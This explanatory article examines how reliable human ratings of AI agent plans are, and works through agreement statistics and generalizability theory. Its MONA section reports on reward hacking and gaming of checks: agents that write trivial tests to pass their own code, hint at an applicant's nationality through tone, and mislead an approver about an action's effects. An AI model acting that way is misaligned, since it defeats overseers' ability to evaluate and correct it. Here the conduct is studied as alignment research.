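# How reliable are human judgments of whether an AI's plan makes sense?

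## What is a person judging when they say an AI's plan makes sense?

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a web browser, a code editor or a payment form, to carry out tasks. Many agents write out a plan before they act. Developers and researchers often ask people whether the plan looks sensible, usually before anyone knows how it will turn out. They use the answers to decide whether the agent may go ahead, which of two agents is better, and what an agent should learn in training. A plausibility rating is a human rater's score for how sensible a plan or a single step looks, given without knowing the outcome. The rater may be a paid crowd worker, an ordinary user or an expert.

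Suppose a user asks an agent to book a weekend in Lisbon for two, flights and hotel, for no more than £700. The agent proposes five steps:

1. Search for return flights that leave on Friday evening.
2. Buy the cheapest pair of tickets.
3. Search for central hotels that fit the remaining money.
4. Book the one with the best reviews.
5. Email both confirmations to the user.

A rater reads the request and the plan, then scores the plan from 1 to 5 before any of it has run. If the rater gives it a 4, what does that score measure?

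The rater may be judging whether the plan is coherent, meaning that its steps fit together and lead towards the goal. This plan does well on coherence, since each step uses what the earlier ones produced. Or the rater may be judging whether the plan is feasible, which depends on whether the agent has a card number and whether the airline's website lets a program check out. A coherent plan can still fail at step 2 for either reason. The rater may also be judging whether the plan will work. Step 2 buys the tickets before step 3 checks hotel prices, so if a festival has filled the hotels that weekend, the two travelers will have tickets but nowhere to stay. Finally, the rater may be judging whether the plan is permitted. The user asked for a booking but may not have agreed to nonrefundable tickets.

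Researchers who write labelling rules have had to separate these questions. The rubric in *VersaPRM* (2025), which covers steps of written reasoning, requires a good step to be correct, easy to verify, appropriate in its context and insightful. A logical step still counts as good if it turns out to lead the wrong way, so the rubric rewards coherence even when the approach fails. It also marks a step as bad if checking it would take extensive effort, even when the step is correct, so a rater who follows it is also partly scoring how easy the plan is to check.

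Asking "Will it work?" also assumes that the agent will follow its plan, so a rater can judge the plan correctly and still be wrong about what the agent will do. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) measure plan quality (whether the plan suits the goal and the environment) separately from adherence (whether the agent completed the steps) and from order. When they gave plans to a generic executor, on three of their four benchmarks fewer than half of the runs kept the declared steps in the declared order.

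It is easy to confuse what an agent can do with what it is allowed to do. In *StepSafe* (2026), a project on stopping agents before a harmful step, one language model labels each proposed step and another checks the label without seeing later events. The checker has a list of errors to look for, including inferring permission from the mere fact that a tool is available. Although these labellers are models, a person could just as easily make the same mistake, for example by assuming that an agent with access to a payment card may use it. In the interviews and survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners cared about whether an action was allowed, but also about whether it matched what they had wanted and whether they could undo it.

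If the form asks only "Does this plan make sense, 1 to 5?", each rater has to decide which question to answer. One gives the Lisbon plan a 2 because of the refunds, and another gives it a 5 because the steps follow from each other, without disagreeing about any facts. The form's wording is part of the framing, which is everything about the presentation that can change without changing the plan, including explanations, the rating scale, the order of the plans and the stated source.

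### Where people give these ratings

The most familiar use of these judgments is to approve a plan before an agent acts on it. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a plan mode for its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent reads files and drafts a plan, but in most sessions it cannot edit the user's code until the user approves. The user can accept the plan, rewrite it in a text editor, or send it back with a note on what to change. xAI's *Plan Mode* describes a similar process for its own agent. *Magentic-UI* (2025), a research system for web tasks, also waits for the user to accept the plan before it starts. Its designers chose this because users know things about how the task should go, may plan better than the agent in some domains, and can watch the execution less closely once they have seen the plan.

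That last reason makes a single read-through of the plan matter a good deal. The first option on Claude Code's approval menu usually accepts the plan and passes the later actions to an automatic classifier, so the plan may be the last thing a person checks before the edits begin.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39 per cent of the plans they see, against 3 per cent of requests for permission to take a single action. It is hard to tell how many of the rejected plans made no sense to the user. The option to reject a plan amounts to "keep planning, with these changes", so the 39 per cent presumably includes plans that users liked but then thought of a way to improve, as well as plans they thought were nonsense.

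Evaluators also score plans to compare agents. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) includes instructions for a language model that judges plan quality. The judge automatically fails its task if it mentions the agent's actions, the tool outputs or the final answer, even when it has been given all of them. This rule is meant to keep the result from influencing the judgment of the plan. People who rate a plan before it runs don't need such a rule, because there is no result yet to influence them.

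To train a model on human ratings, developers have people score a sample of its outputs, then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those scores, because nobody can rate millions of outputs by hand. They then train the first model using these predictions as its reward, which shifts it towards whatever scores well, including outputs that score well only because of a quirk in the ratings. The usual name for this is reward hacking, which *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines as earning high reward in a way the designers would not want if they understood it. One of its examples is a chatbot that tells users what they would like to hear.

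### MONA: training on what seems sensible

The same paper proposes the clearest case of training that rests on plausibility judgments. The method comes from Google DeepMind, and its full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It alters ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and reward. At step *i*, in situation $s_i$, ordinary training favours the action that maximises the reward now plus all the reward expected later:

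$$a_i = \arg\max_a \Big[\, r(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j) \Big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $\gamma$ is a discount that can make later rewards count for less. The sum on the right gives the agent a reason to plan. It also gives the agent a reason to cheat in one particular way, because an early step can raise later rewards by corrupting the measurement. In one of the paper's experiments, an agent writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code that has to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, and then trivial code to match.

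MONA removes the sum and puts a forecast in its place:

$$a_i = \arg\max_a \big[\, r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a) \,\big]$$

The term $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Buying the Lisbon tickets at step 2 would earn approval only if the overseer thought at that moment that it was a good idea. The optimisation has a horizon of one step, so any foresight in the reward has to come from the overseer.

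Farquhar and colleagues rank several ways for the overseer to give approval. In the most cautious version, the overseer approves an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task personally. They expect a different version to suit most cases, in which the overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without watching what the agent then does. They prefer this version because they think evaluating a plan is easier than making one and carrying it out. That may well be true, but evaluating a plan can still be hard, and the method relies heavily on it.

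The approval must not depend on what happens after the action, even though the outcome seems like the best evidence available. An overseer who scores actions by their results will reward anything that leads to good-looking results, including routes the overseer would have refused if anyone had described them. Scoring by results therefore indirectly restores the deleted sum.

In a simulated loan office, an agent first rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it using only the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicts the right decision and cash flow predicts it only 70 per cent of the time, which gives the agent an incentive to hint at nationality in the rewrite. When a language model judged the rewrites on their own, the MONA agent's decisions did not depend on nationality. The researchers then had a frozen decision-making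 model finish each case and used its result to score the rewrite. Under this scoring, the agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewrite, and the frozen model responded to it.

In both of the paper's experiments with language models, the approver was itself a language model. The results therefore bear on the method, and leave open how good human approval would be. (The paper also tries deliberately noisy approval in a toy grid world, and Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, has since tried approvers that learn from data.)

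Relying on what seems sensible can rule out good plans. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, Move 37, that top players first thought was a blunder and later understood to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because no human overseer would have approved it in advance. They do not recommend MONA for current systems, where they think developers can still catch and patch most bad behaviour.

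MONA does not prevent deception within a single step. In *MONA*, the blog post that accompanied the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah concede that the agent still has an incentive to make its plan seem as good as possible. The paper shows formally that an agent trained this way gains nothing by influencing later rewards but can still gain by influencing the present approval, for instance by giving a human rater a false idea of where the action leads. The method allows the agent to explain itself before the rating, but doing so makes this kind of hacking more likely. They advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, which assumes that someone has measured that limit.

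A commenter on the post worried that agents would simply learn to please the judge. One reply gave the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer approves a click on "Menu". The agent should then go back, and the overseer should approve that. Having seen the history, the overseer should not immediately repeat the mistake, so the agent wastes a click but still books the table. This is a fair answer for lapses of attention, but it does not help with a mistake that the rater would make at every look and that other raters would make too.

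### The older practice of rating steps

Before MONA, people were already labelling the steps of AI reasoning, mostly in mathematics, a practice called process supervision. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), annotators saw a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first major mistake, meaning either incorrect information or a step that someone would have to undo before reaching the right answer. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) collected 800,000 labels in a broadly similar way. A positive label meant the step was "correct and reasonable", and a neutral one could mean it was technically valid but a poor suggestion.

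Unlike people rating the Lisbon plan, the annotators had a reference solution, and the labelling screen that Lightman and colleagues reproduce shows the correct answer beside the problem. A weekend away has no answer key, so people are probably less consistent when they judge plans than when they judge algebra.

Automatic and semi-automatic methods have since replaced much of the human labour, and *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a range of them. One common technique samples many continuations from a given step and counts how many reach the known answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that this keeps the label anchored to the final target. The label therefore measures whether a step will work rather than whether it looks sensible, so MONA rules it out as a form of approval. Step ratings alone do not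 give MONA's protection either. If ordinary training still passes later rewards back to earlier steps, the agent learns a process that looks good and also collects the final reward, whether or not it does so legitimately.

### Agreement and being right

Suppose all the raters now judge the same question, whether the plan will deliver the weekend for £700 or less. Three of them score three plans, and then someone carries out each plan. The numbers are invented.

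| Plan | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: cheapest flight, then a hotel | 5 | 5 | 5 | £790 |
| B: package deal | 3 | 3 | 3 | £690 |
| C: compare hotel prices twice, then buy | 2 | 2 | 2 | £640 |

All three raters assumed the advertised fare was the full fare, but plan A's airline charges extra for cabin bags. Plan C looked fussy to everyone.

These ratings have high reliability, which is the share of the variance in ratings that would recur if someone repeated the measurement under other acceptable conditions, such as with different raters of the same kind or on a different day. But they have very low validity, which is how far ratings track what they are meant to measure, here whether the plan is good. They rank the plans in exactly the wrong order because of a shared error, a mistake that most raters make in the same direction. Comparing the raters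 with one another cannot reveal this error, and adding forty more who read fares the same way would only make the wrong ranking look more secure. Averaging over more raters would have helped if their mistakes had gone in different directions.

A similar pattern has appeared in real data. Anthropic paid for a study of 1,053 professional testers who were approving a coding agent's actions, and partway through each session one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Two testers picked at random would have agreed about 77 per cent of the time, and in nearly all of those cases both would have been wrong. The testers were judging single commands in a practice environment, and fatigue seems to explain some of the failures, since they caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent of those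 that appeared after fifty or more prompts. Users seem to review plans more carefully, judging by how often they send them back, so 13.6 per cent is a poor estimate of how often people catch a bad plan.

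## How is agreement between raters measured, and what can the numbers hide?

Inter-rater reliability is how consistently different raters score the same plans. Researchers measure it because a score that depends mostly on who read the plan cannot be a good guide to whether the plan makes sense. However, agreement among raters does not prove that they are right. There are dozens of statistics for measuring reliability, and they can give very different values for the same ratings.

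### Two raters and a yes/no verdict

Suppose two raters read the same 100 plans and call each one "sensible" or "not sensible":

| | Rater 2: sensible | Rater 2: not sensible |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1: sensible** | 85 | 5 |
| **Rater 1: not sensible** | 5 | 5 |

The simplest statistic is percent agreement, the share of plans on which both gave the same verdict. Here it is 90 per cent.

That sounds good, but each rater said "sensible" 90 times out of 100. Two people who said "sensible" to a random 90 per cent of the plans, without reading any, would both say it on 81 per cent of them (0.9 × 0.9) and both say "not sensible" on 1 per cent. They would agree 82 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

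$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. These two raters agreed more often than expected by chance, but by less than half of the maximum possible margin.

Kappa also depends heavily on the base rate, here the share of plans that the raters call sensible. In every row below, the raters agree on 90 plans and disagree on 10, five in each direction.

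| Both "sensible" | Both "not sensible" | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 70 | 20 | 90% | 62.5% | 0.73 |
| 85 | 5 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |
| 90 | 0 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |

As an agent improves, kappa among the people checking its plans can fall, even if they check as carefully as before. If two raters each misjudge one plan in twenty, at random and independently of each other, they will agree on about 90 per cent of plans, whatever share of the plans is good. But their kappa will be 0.81 if half the plans are good and 0.45 if 95 per cent are.

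The same thing happens in real data. The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease* gives the answers of 94 schoolchildren who were asked, once on a questionnaire and once in an interview, whether they had ever smoked. The two answers matched for 91.5 per cent of the children. About two thirds had said yes, so chance agreement was fairly low and kappa works out at 0.80. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters applied a checklist to extracts from medical records. On one item they agreed 97 per cent of the time, yet Fleiss's kappa, a version for more than two raters, was 0.027. On five other items, all the raters gave the same answer every time. Chance agreement was therefore also 100 per cent, and kappa was undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

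Statisticians disagree about what to do with such results. McHugh, in a guide for health researchers, objects that $p_e$ describes raters who guess independently on every item, which poorly describes trained raters. Gwet has proposed alternative coefficients. The prevalence-adjusted kappa sets chance agreement at 50 per cent for yes/no verdicts. It gives 0.80 in all four rows of the table only because it is percent agreement on a different scale.

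The low kappa in the original example reflects real disagreement about which plans were not sensible. Of the 15 plans that at least one rater called "not sensible", both raters gave that label to only 5. For anyone relying on these raters to stop bad plans, that one in three matters more than the 90 per cent agreement overall. However, a kappa of 0.44 in one study and 0.80 in another does not show that the second study had better raters. McHugh recommends calculating both percent agreement and kappa. Publishing the four counts is better still, because readers can then calculate either one.

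### Ordered scales, larger panels and missing ratings

On a scale from 1 to 5, plain kappa treats ratings of 4 and 5 as the same amount of disagreement as ratings of 1 and 5. Weighted kappa counts a disagreement more heavily the further apart the two ratings are. With squared weights, a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one.

Krippendorff's alpha is more general. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines it through disagreement:

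$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same plan, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between any two ratings drawn from the whole pool. For yes/no verdicts, a disagreement counts as 1 and a match as 0. For numerical scores, researchers usually take the squared difference. In the example of 100 plans, $D_o$ is 0.10 and $D_e$ is 0.181, so alpha is about 0.45. This value is almost the same as kappa, and base rates cause the same problem for alpha.

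Alpha's main practical advantage is that it can be calculated even when some ratings are missing. If one of three raters skips a plan, the calculation still includes the pair of ratings from the other two. In *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, Hayes and Krippendorff propose alpha as the standard measure for this kind of work because it suits any number of raters and any type of scale, with or without missing ratings.

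The other common choice for numerical scores is the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. It starts by treating each score as a sum:

$$\text{score} = \text{overall average} + \text{plan effect} + \text{rater effect} + \text{remainder}$$

The plan effect is how far the plan is above or below the average plan, and the rater effect is how lenient or harsh the rater is. The remainder covers everything else, including a particular rater's reaction to a particular plan and carelessness. The variances are $\sigma^2_p$ for plans, $\sigma^2_r$ for raters and $\sigma^2_{pr}$ for the remainder. An ICC is the plan variance divided by the sum of the plan variance and whatever variance counts as error.

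The following table, which extends one in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, shows where each coefficient fits.

| Type of rating | Raters | Coefficient | Missing ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no or unordered labels | Two | Cohen's kappa | No |
| Ordered scale | Two | Weighted kappa | No |
| Yes/no or unordered labels | More than two | Fleiss's kappa | No |
| Any of these, or numerical scores | Two or more | Krippendorff's alpha | Yes |
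| Numerical scores | Two or more | ICC | Yes, with a suitable estimation method |

Many researchers also use the ICC for 1-to-5 ratings. Doing so assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. Stanford AIMS Lab says this is usually defensible when the scale has at least five roughly evenly spaced points.

### Why correlation is not agreement

Suppose rater 1 gives three plans the scores 1, 2 and 3, and rater 2 gives the same plans 3, 4 and 5. Rater 2 always scores two points higher, so the Pearson correlation between them is a perfect 1, even though they never give a plan the same score. If a plan needs at least a 3 to go ahead, rater 1 approves one plan and rater 2 approves all three.

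Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, distinguish two ideas here. Consistency means that one rater's score equals another's plus a constant, $y = x + c$. Absolute agreement means that $y = x$. For a single rater the two ICCs are:

$$\text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{\sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_p + \sigma^2_{pr}} \qquad \text{ICC}_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{\sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_p + \sigma^2_r + \sigma^2_{pr}}$$

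A researcher could honestly report 0, 0.33 or 1 for the six scores in this example, depending on the coefficient. The plan variance is 1, the rater variance is 2 and there is no residual variance, so the consistency ICC is 1 and the agreement ICC is 0.33. Alpha, calculated with squared differences, is 0 because two ratings of the same plan differ by as much on average as two ratings picked from anywhere in the pool.

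Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark explain in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* that the choice between absolute agreement and consistency depends on how people will use the ratings. Absolute agreement is appropriate when plans must reach a fixed score to be approved. Consistency is enough if the aim is only to rank plans and every rater scores every plan, because a harsh rater then lowers all the scores equally.

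Large studies, though, often have different people rate different plans. One plan may then get two harsh raters and another two lenient ones, so a difference in severity looks like a difference in quality. Ten Hove and colleagues show that some of the rater variance then counts as error even when the aim is only to rank the plans. The less the raters overlap, the more of that variance counts, and if no two plans share a rater, the two ICCs are the same. A team that gives each plan its own set of crowd workers therefore can't ignore differences in harshness just because it only wants a ranking.

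### One rater or the average of several

Averaging over several raters reduces error, because one person's harshness or carelessness partly cancels another's. If one rater has reliability $\rho$, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of $k$ raters:

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.5$ and three raters, this is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. Dividing the error variance in the ICC by three gives the same result. The calculation assumes that the raters are interchangeable and make their errors independently, so it will overestimate reliability if they discuss the plans before rating them.

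Readers can easily mistake the reliability of an average for the reliability of one rater. If the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.75, a single rater's reliability is only 0.5. The lower figure applies when one user decides whether a coding agent may go ahead, and the higher one applies when a developer trains a reward model on the average of three scores. Ten Hove and colleagues tell researchers to choose the figure based on how many people will do the rating in practice, though estimating even a single rater's reliability requires at least two raters per plan.

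### The customary cut-offs

Researchers usually describe the coefficient with a word, and the best-known labels come from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). Landis and Koch called agreement slight for a kappa up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80, and almost perfect above that. The two raters in the first example have moderate agreement on this scale.

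Landis and Koch introduced their labels for levels of agreement, such as "substantial", to discuss one example consistently. Two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, had each sorted the same patients' records into four grades, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. They chose the same grade for 43 per cent of the Winnipeg patients and 48 per cent of the New Orleans patients. Landis and Koch called the divisions between their labels "clearly arbitrary" but useful as benchmarks for this example. The labels are now used in many fields. *Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI* (Nathan, Guha and Kumar, 2026) reports "substantial agreement" among the people whose annotations were used to tune and check automatic evaluators of plans. The term presumably comes from Landis and Koch's scale, where it covers kappa values from 0.61 to 0.80.

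McHugh thinks the labels are too generous and would treat any kappa below 0.60 as inadequate. That may be a sensible standard for a clinical laboratory, but the argument for it is weak. McHugh interprets a kappa of 0.61 much like 61 per cent agreement, then counts every disagreement as an error and every agreement as correct, even though two raters can easily agree on a wrong answer.

In the textbook *Content Analysis*, Krippendorff advises a stricter rule of relying on data only when alpha is at least 0.800 and drawing only tentative conclusions when it is between 0.667 and 0.800. These numbers are conventions too, and Krippendorff says the standard should depend on how serious the consequences of a wrong conclusion would be. A threshold that is good enough for comparing two research prototypes may be far too low for approving payments.

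The base-rate problem makes any fixed threshold unreliable. Agreement between the raters who misjudge one plan in twenty counts as "almost perfect" when half the plans are good and "moderate" when nearly all are. The choice of coefficient can matter even more. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and Van der Ark (2018), in *On the Usefulness of Interrater Reliability Coefficients*, compared 20 coefficients across four datasets. In one, an artificial set where four raters score the credibility of 20 videotaped testimonies, the coefficients ranged from 0.04 to 0.92. Even those meant for numerical scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.92, so a researcher could have called the agreement in the same ratings either "slight" or "almost perfect".

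Many people interpret the ICC using the bands that Koo and Li suggested in a chiropractic journal: below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good, and above 0.9 excellent. Koo and Li apply the bands to the whole 95 per cent confidence interval. In their example, an ICC of 0.932 with an interval from 0.879 to 0.965 counts as "good to excellent" because the interval starts below 0.9.

They also warn that an ICC can be low because the things being rated hardly differ. Suppose the error variance is 0.5. If the plans come from many agents of mixed quality and have a variance of 1.5, the ICC is 0.75. If they all come from one competent agent and have a variance of 0.25, the ICC for the same raters is 0.33.

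In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues used these bands for a different purpose, to measure how consistently an agent performs when it attempts the same questions many times. On the hardest level of GAIA, a benchmark of questions that need reasoning and tools, a GPT-4o agent with web search got 6.6 per cent right and had an ICC of 0.304. They attribute the low ICC mainly to erratic behaviour, but acknowledge that it can also occur when questions differ too little in difficulty.

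### The source of disagreement, and errors that everyone shares

If a study reports an agreement ICC of 0.5 for single raters, half the variance in the scores comes from something other than differences between the plans, but the ICC does not show what. Some raters may be harsher than others, in which case subtracting each rater's average would remove much of the disagreement. The raters may be answering different questions, like the two readers of the Lisbon plan, one of whom cared about refunds and the other about coherence. In that case the form needs rewording. Or each rater may be inconsistent and would give the same plan a different score tomorrow.

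Comparing the consistency ICC with the agreement ICC helps to identify harshness, because a higher consistency ICC is a sign of systematic differences between raters (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, *Intraclass correlation*, 2019). The comparison does not help to distinguish raters who use different criteria from raters who score erratically, because when each rater scores each plan only once, both effects are included in the residual variance. Separating them requires repeated ratings and a method, such as generalizability theory, that divides the variance among several sources at once.

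None of these coefficients can detect an error that all the raters share. For the three raters who ranked the Lisbon plans backwards, kappa, alpha and both ICCs would equal 1. Correcting for chance wouldn't change this, because the correction accounts for matches between guesses, and these raters weren't guessing. As the number of raters grows, the reliability given by the Spearman–Brown formula approaches 1 for any $\rho$ above zero, even if the raters agree on a mistake.

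Changing how answers are presented can reveal some shared errors. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of judges who favour whichever answer they see first. Two such judges will agree with each other, but each will contradict their own earlier verdict when the order is swapped. Reordering would not reveal the Lisbon raters' mistake about baggage fees, because someone would have to look up what the tickets really cost.

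## How does generalizability theory separate raters, tasks and chance?

Generalizability theory separates the sources of error that an intraclass correlation combines. Psychologists developed it for tests of people. In *Theory of generalizability*, Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser (1963) treated reliability as how well one can generalise from a single observation to a universe of observations. In *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance*, Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam (1965) worked out the theory for scores that depend on two aspects of the measuring procedure, such as the task and the rater. The standard works are a 1972 monograph by Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam and a 2001 textbook by Robert Brennan.

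Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, quote the monograph's central idea that the score in hand is "only one of many scores that might serve the same purpose". If a rater gives the Lisbon plan a 4, the developer would have been just as willing to use a score from another competent rater, or from the same rater on another day. The average of all acceptable scores is the plan's universe score, and a rating is reliable if it tends to be close to that average. Whoever runs the study decides which scores are acceptable. One team might accept scores from any adult who has booked a flight and another only from travel agents, and the two teams could get quite different reliabilities for the same form.

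In generalizability theory, the object of measurement is the thing whose differences count as signal. A facet is a condition of measurement that can vary, such as the rater, the task, the occasion or the framing.

### Seven sources of variance

Brennan's *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* analyzes a science assessment that California ran in schools in 1989–90. Students moved through five stations, spending about fifteen minutes at each. At one they worked out which materials conduct electricity, and at another they tested lake water to find out why fish were dying. Three raters scored every student's answers to every task from 0 to 4. Students are the objects of measurement, and tasks and raters are the facets.

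The model treats each score as a sum:

$$X_{ptr} = \mu + \nu_p + \nu_t + \nu_r + \nu_{pt} + \nu_{pr} + \nu_{tr} + \nu_{ptr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, and each $\nu$ is a shift due to the person $p$, the task $t$, the rater $r$ or some combination of them. The model assumes that these effects are uncorrelated, so their seven variances, called variance components, add up to the total variance of a single score.

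| Source | Variance | Share | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.298 | 29% | Some students do better than others on average |
| Task | 0.092 | 9% | Some tasks are harder than others |
| Rater | 0.003 | <1% | Some raters are harsher than others |
| Person × task | 0.493 | 48% | Students rank differently on different tasks |
| Person × rater | 0.000 | 0% | Some raters favour particular students, whatever the task |
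| Task × rater | 0.002 | <1% | Some raters are harsher on particular tasks |
| Residual | 0.148 | 14% | Everything else, including chance |

Almost half the variance comes from students doing well on one task and badly on another, while very little comes from the raters. Brennan attributes the small rater effects to a clear scoring guide and good training, and notes that raters have not always agreed so well. Studies from 1912 and 1913 found that teachers disagreed widely when grading essays and geometry answers. Someone who rates an AI's plan by answering "Does this make sense, 1 to 5?" has no scoring guide, so we can't assume that rater effects would be as small.

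The method only partly isolates chance. The residual still combines chance with a rater's particular reaction to one student's answer on one task, and only repeated ratings of the same answers could separate the two. But crossing tasks with raters does separate chance from a rater's consistent preference for certain students, because only the preference persists across tasks. A single score per rater and plan would leave them combined.

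Researchers usually estimate the components by comparing averages. In an exercise from Brennan's *Generalizability Theory*, 100 people answer five essay questions and six raters score all the answers. The people's average scores differ partly because some of them write better. They would also differ somewhat if everyone wrote equally well, because of the interactions and chance, so the formula subtracts that part:

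$$\hat\sigma^2_p = \frac{MS_p - MS_{pt} - MS_{pr} + MS_{ptr}}{n_t n_r} = \frac{6.20 - 1.60 - 0.26 + 0.16}{5 \times 6} = 0.15$$

Each $MS$ is a mean square, which measures how much the averages for that source vary. The last term is added back because the two subtractions remove the residual twice.

### Why ten tasks and one rater can beat five tasks and three raters

A decision study uses the variance components to calculate the reliability that a different number of tasks or raters would give, without collecting new ratings. It divides each component that involves tasks but not raters by the number of tasks $n_t$, each component that involves raters but not tasks by the number of raters $n_r$, and each component that involves both by their product $n_t n_r$.

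Which components count as error depends on how people will use the scores, as with the consistency and agreement versions of the intraclass correlation. For ranking students who all face the same tasks and raters, the generalizability coefficient includes only errors that involve the person:

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_p + \sigma^2_\delta}, \qquad \sigma^2_\delta = \frac{\sigma^2_{pt}}{n_t} + \frac{\sigma^2_{pr}}{n_r} + \frac{\sigma^2_{ptr}}{n_t n_r}$$

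If students must reach a fixed score to pass, a hard task or a harsh rater can fail someone who would otherwise have passed. The index of dependability adds those errors:

$$\Phi = \frac{\sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_p + \sigma^2_\Delta}, \qquad \sigma^2_\Delta = \sigma^2_\delta + \frac{\sigma^2_t}{n_t} + \frac{\sigma^2_r}{n_r} + \frac{\sigma^2_{tr}}{n_t n_r}$$

With five tasks and three raters, the coefficient for ranking the Californian students is

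$$\frac{0.298}{0.298 + 0.493/5 + 0.000/3 + 0.148/15} = 0.73$$

and with ten tasks and one rater it is

$$\frac{0.298}{0.298 + 0.493/10 + 0.000/1 + 0.148/10} = 0.82$$

The second design is more reliable even though it needs ten scores per student instead of fifteen, because the large person-by-task component shrinks only when students do more tasks. Extra raters all read answers to the same five tasks, so a student who happens to be good at those five keeps the advantage however many people mark the work. With five tasks, even an unlimited number of raters would raise the coefficient only to 0.75.

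The table adds three designs to the two that Brennan reports, using the same components.

| Tasks | Raters | Scores per student | For ranking ($E\rho^2$) | For a fixed threshold ($\Phi$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 15 | 1 | 15 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

The Spearman–Brown formula would overestimate the benefit of adding raters here. It predicts that doubling the measurement will raise reliability from 0.73 to 0.85, but doubling the raters from three to six raises it only to 0.74. The formula assumes that all the error is halved, while extra raters reduce only a small part of it. Brennan warns that the formula does not apply to measurements with more than one facet.

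Adding tasks took a lot of work in California, where somebody had to set up each station and every student needed another fifteen minutes. It should take much less with an AI agent, which can write another plan in seconds, although people still have to read the plans. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that in fully automated pipelines, more items, prompt wordings and repeat runs require only extra calls to a model. The advantage of more tasks also holds when models do the marking. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), two essay tasks and two raters gave a coefficient of 0.81 with human raters and 0.71 with AI raters, and adding tasks raised both.

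### Comparing agents and rewarding plans

The method carries over most directly when a developer wants to know which of several agents is better at planning. Each agent writes a plan for every task, and every rater scores every plan. The model is the same, with an agent $a$ in place of the student:

$$X_{atr} = \mu + \nu_a + \nu_t + \nu_r + \nu_{at} + \nu_{ar} + \nu_{tr} + \nu_{atr}$$

The signal is $\sigma^2_a$, the variance between agents after averaging over tasks and raters. An agent that plans holidays well and tax returns badly contributes to $\sigma^2_{at}$, the agent-by-task interaction. This variance counts as error when comparing agents overall, and only adding more tasks reduces its effect.

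Training on plan ratings usually raises a different question, namely which of several plans for the same task deserves more reward. A plan for Lisbon is not an attempt at a tax return, so each plan belongs to one task. Statisticians would call the plans "nested" in tasks and write $p{:}t$, where $p$ now stands for a plan:

$$X_{ptr} = \mu + \nu_t + \nu_{p:t} + \nu_r + \nu_{tr} + \nu_{pr:t}$$

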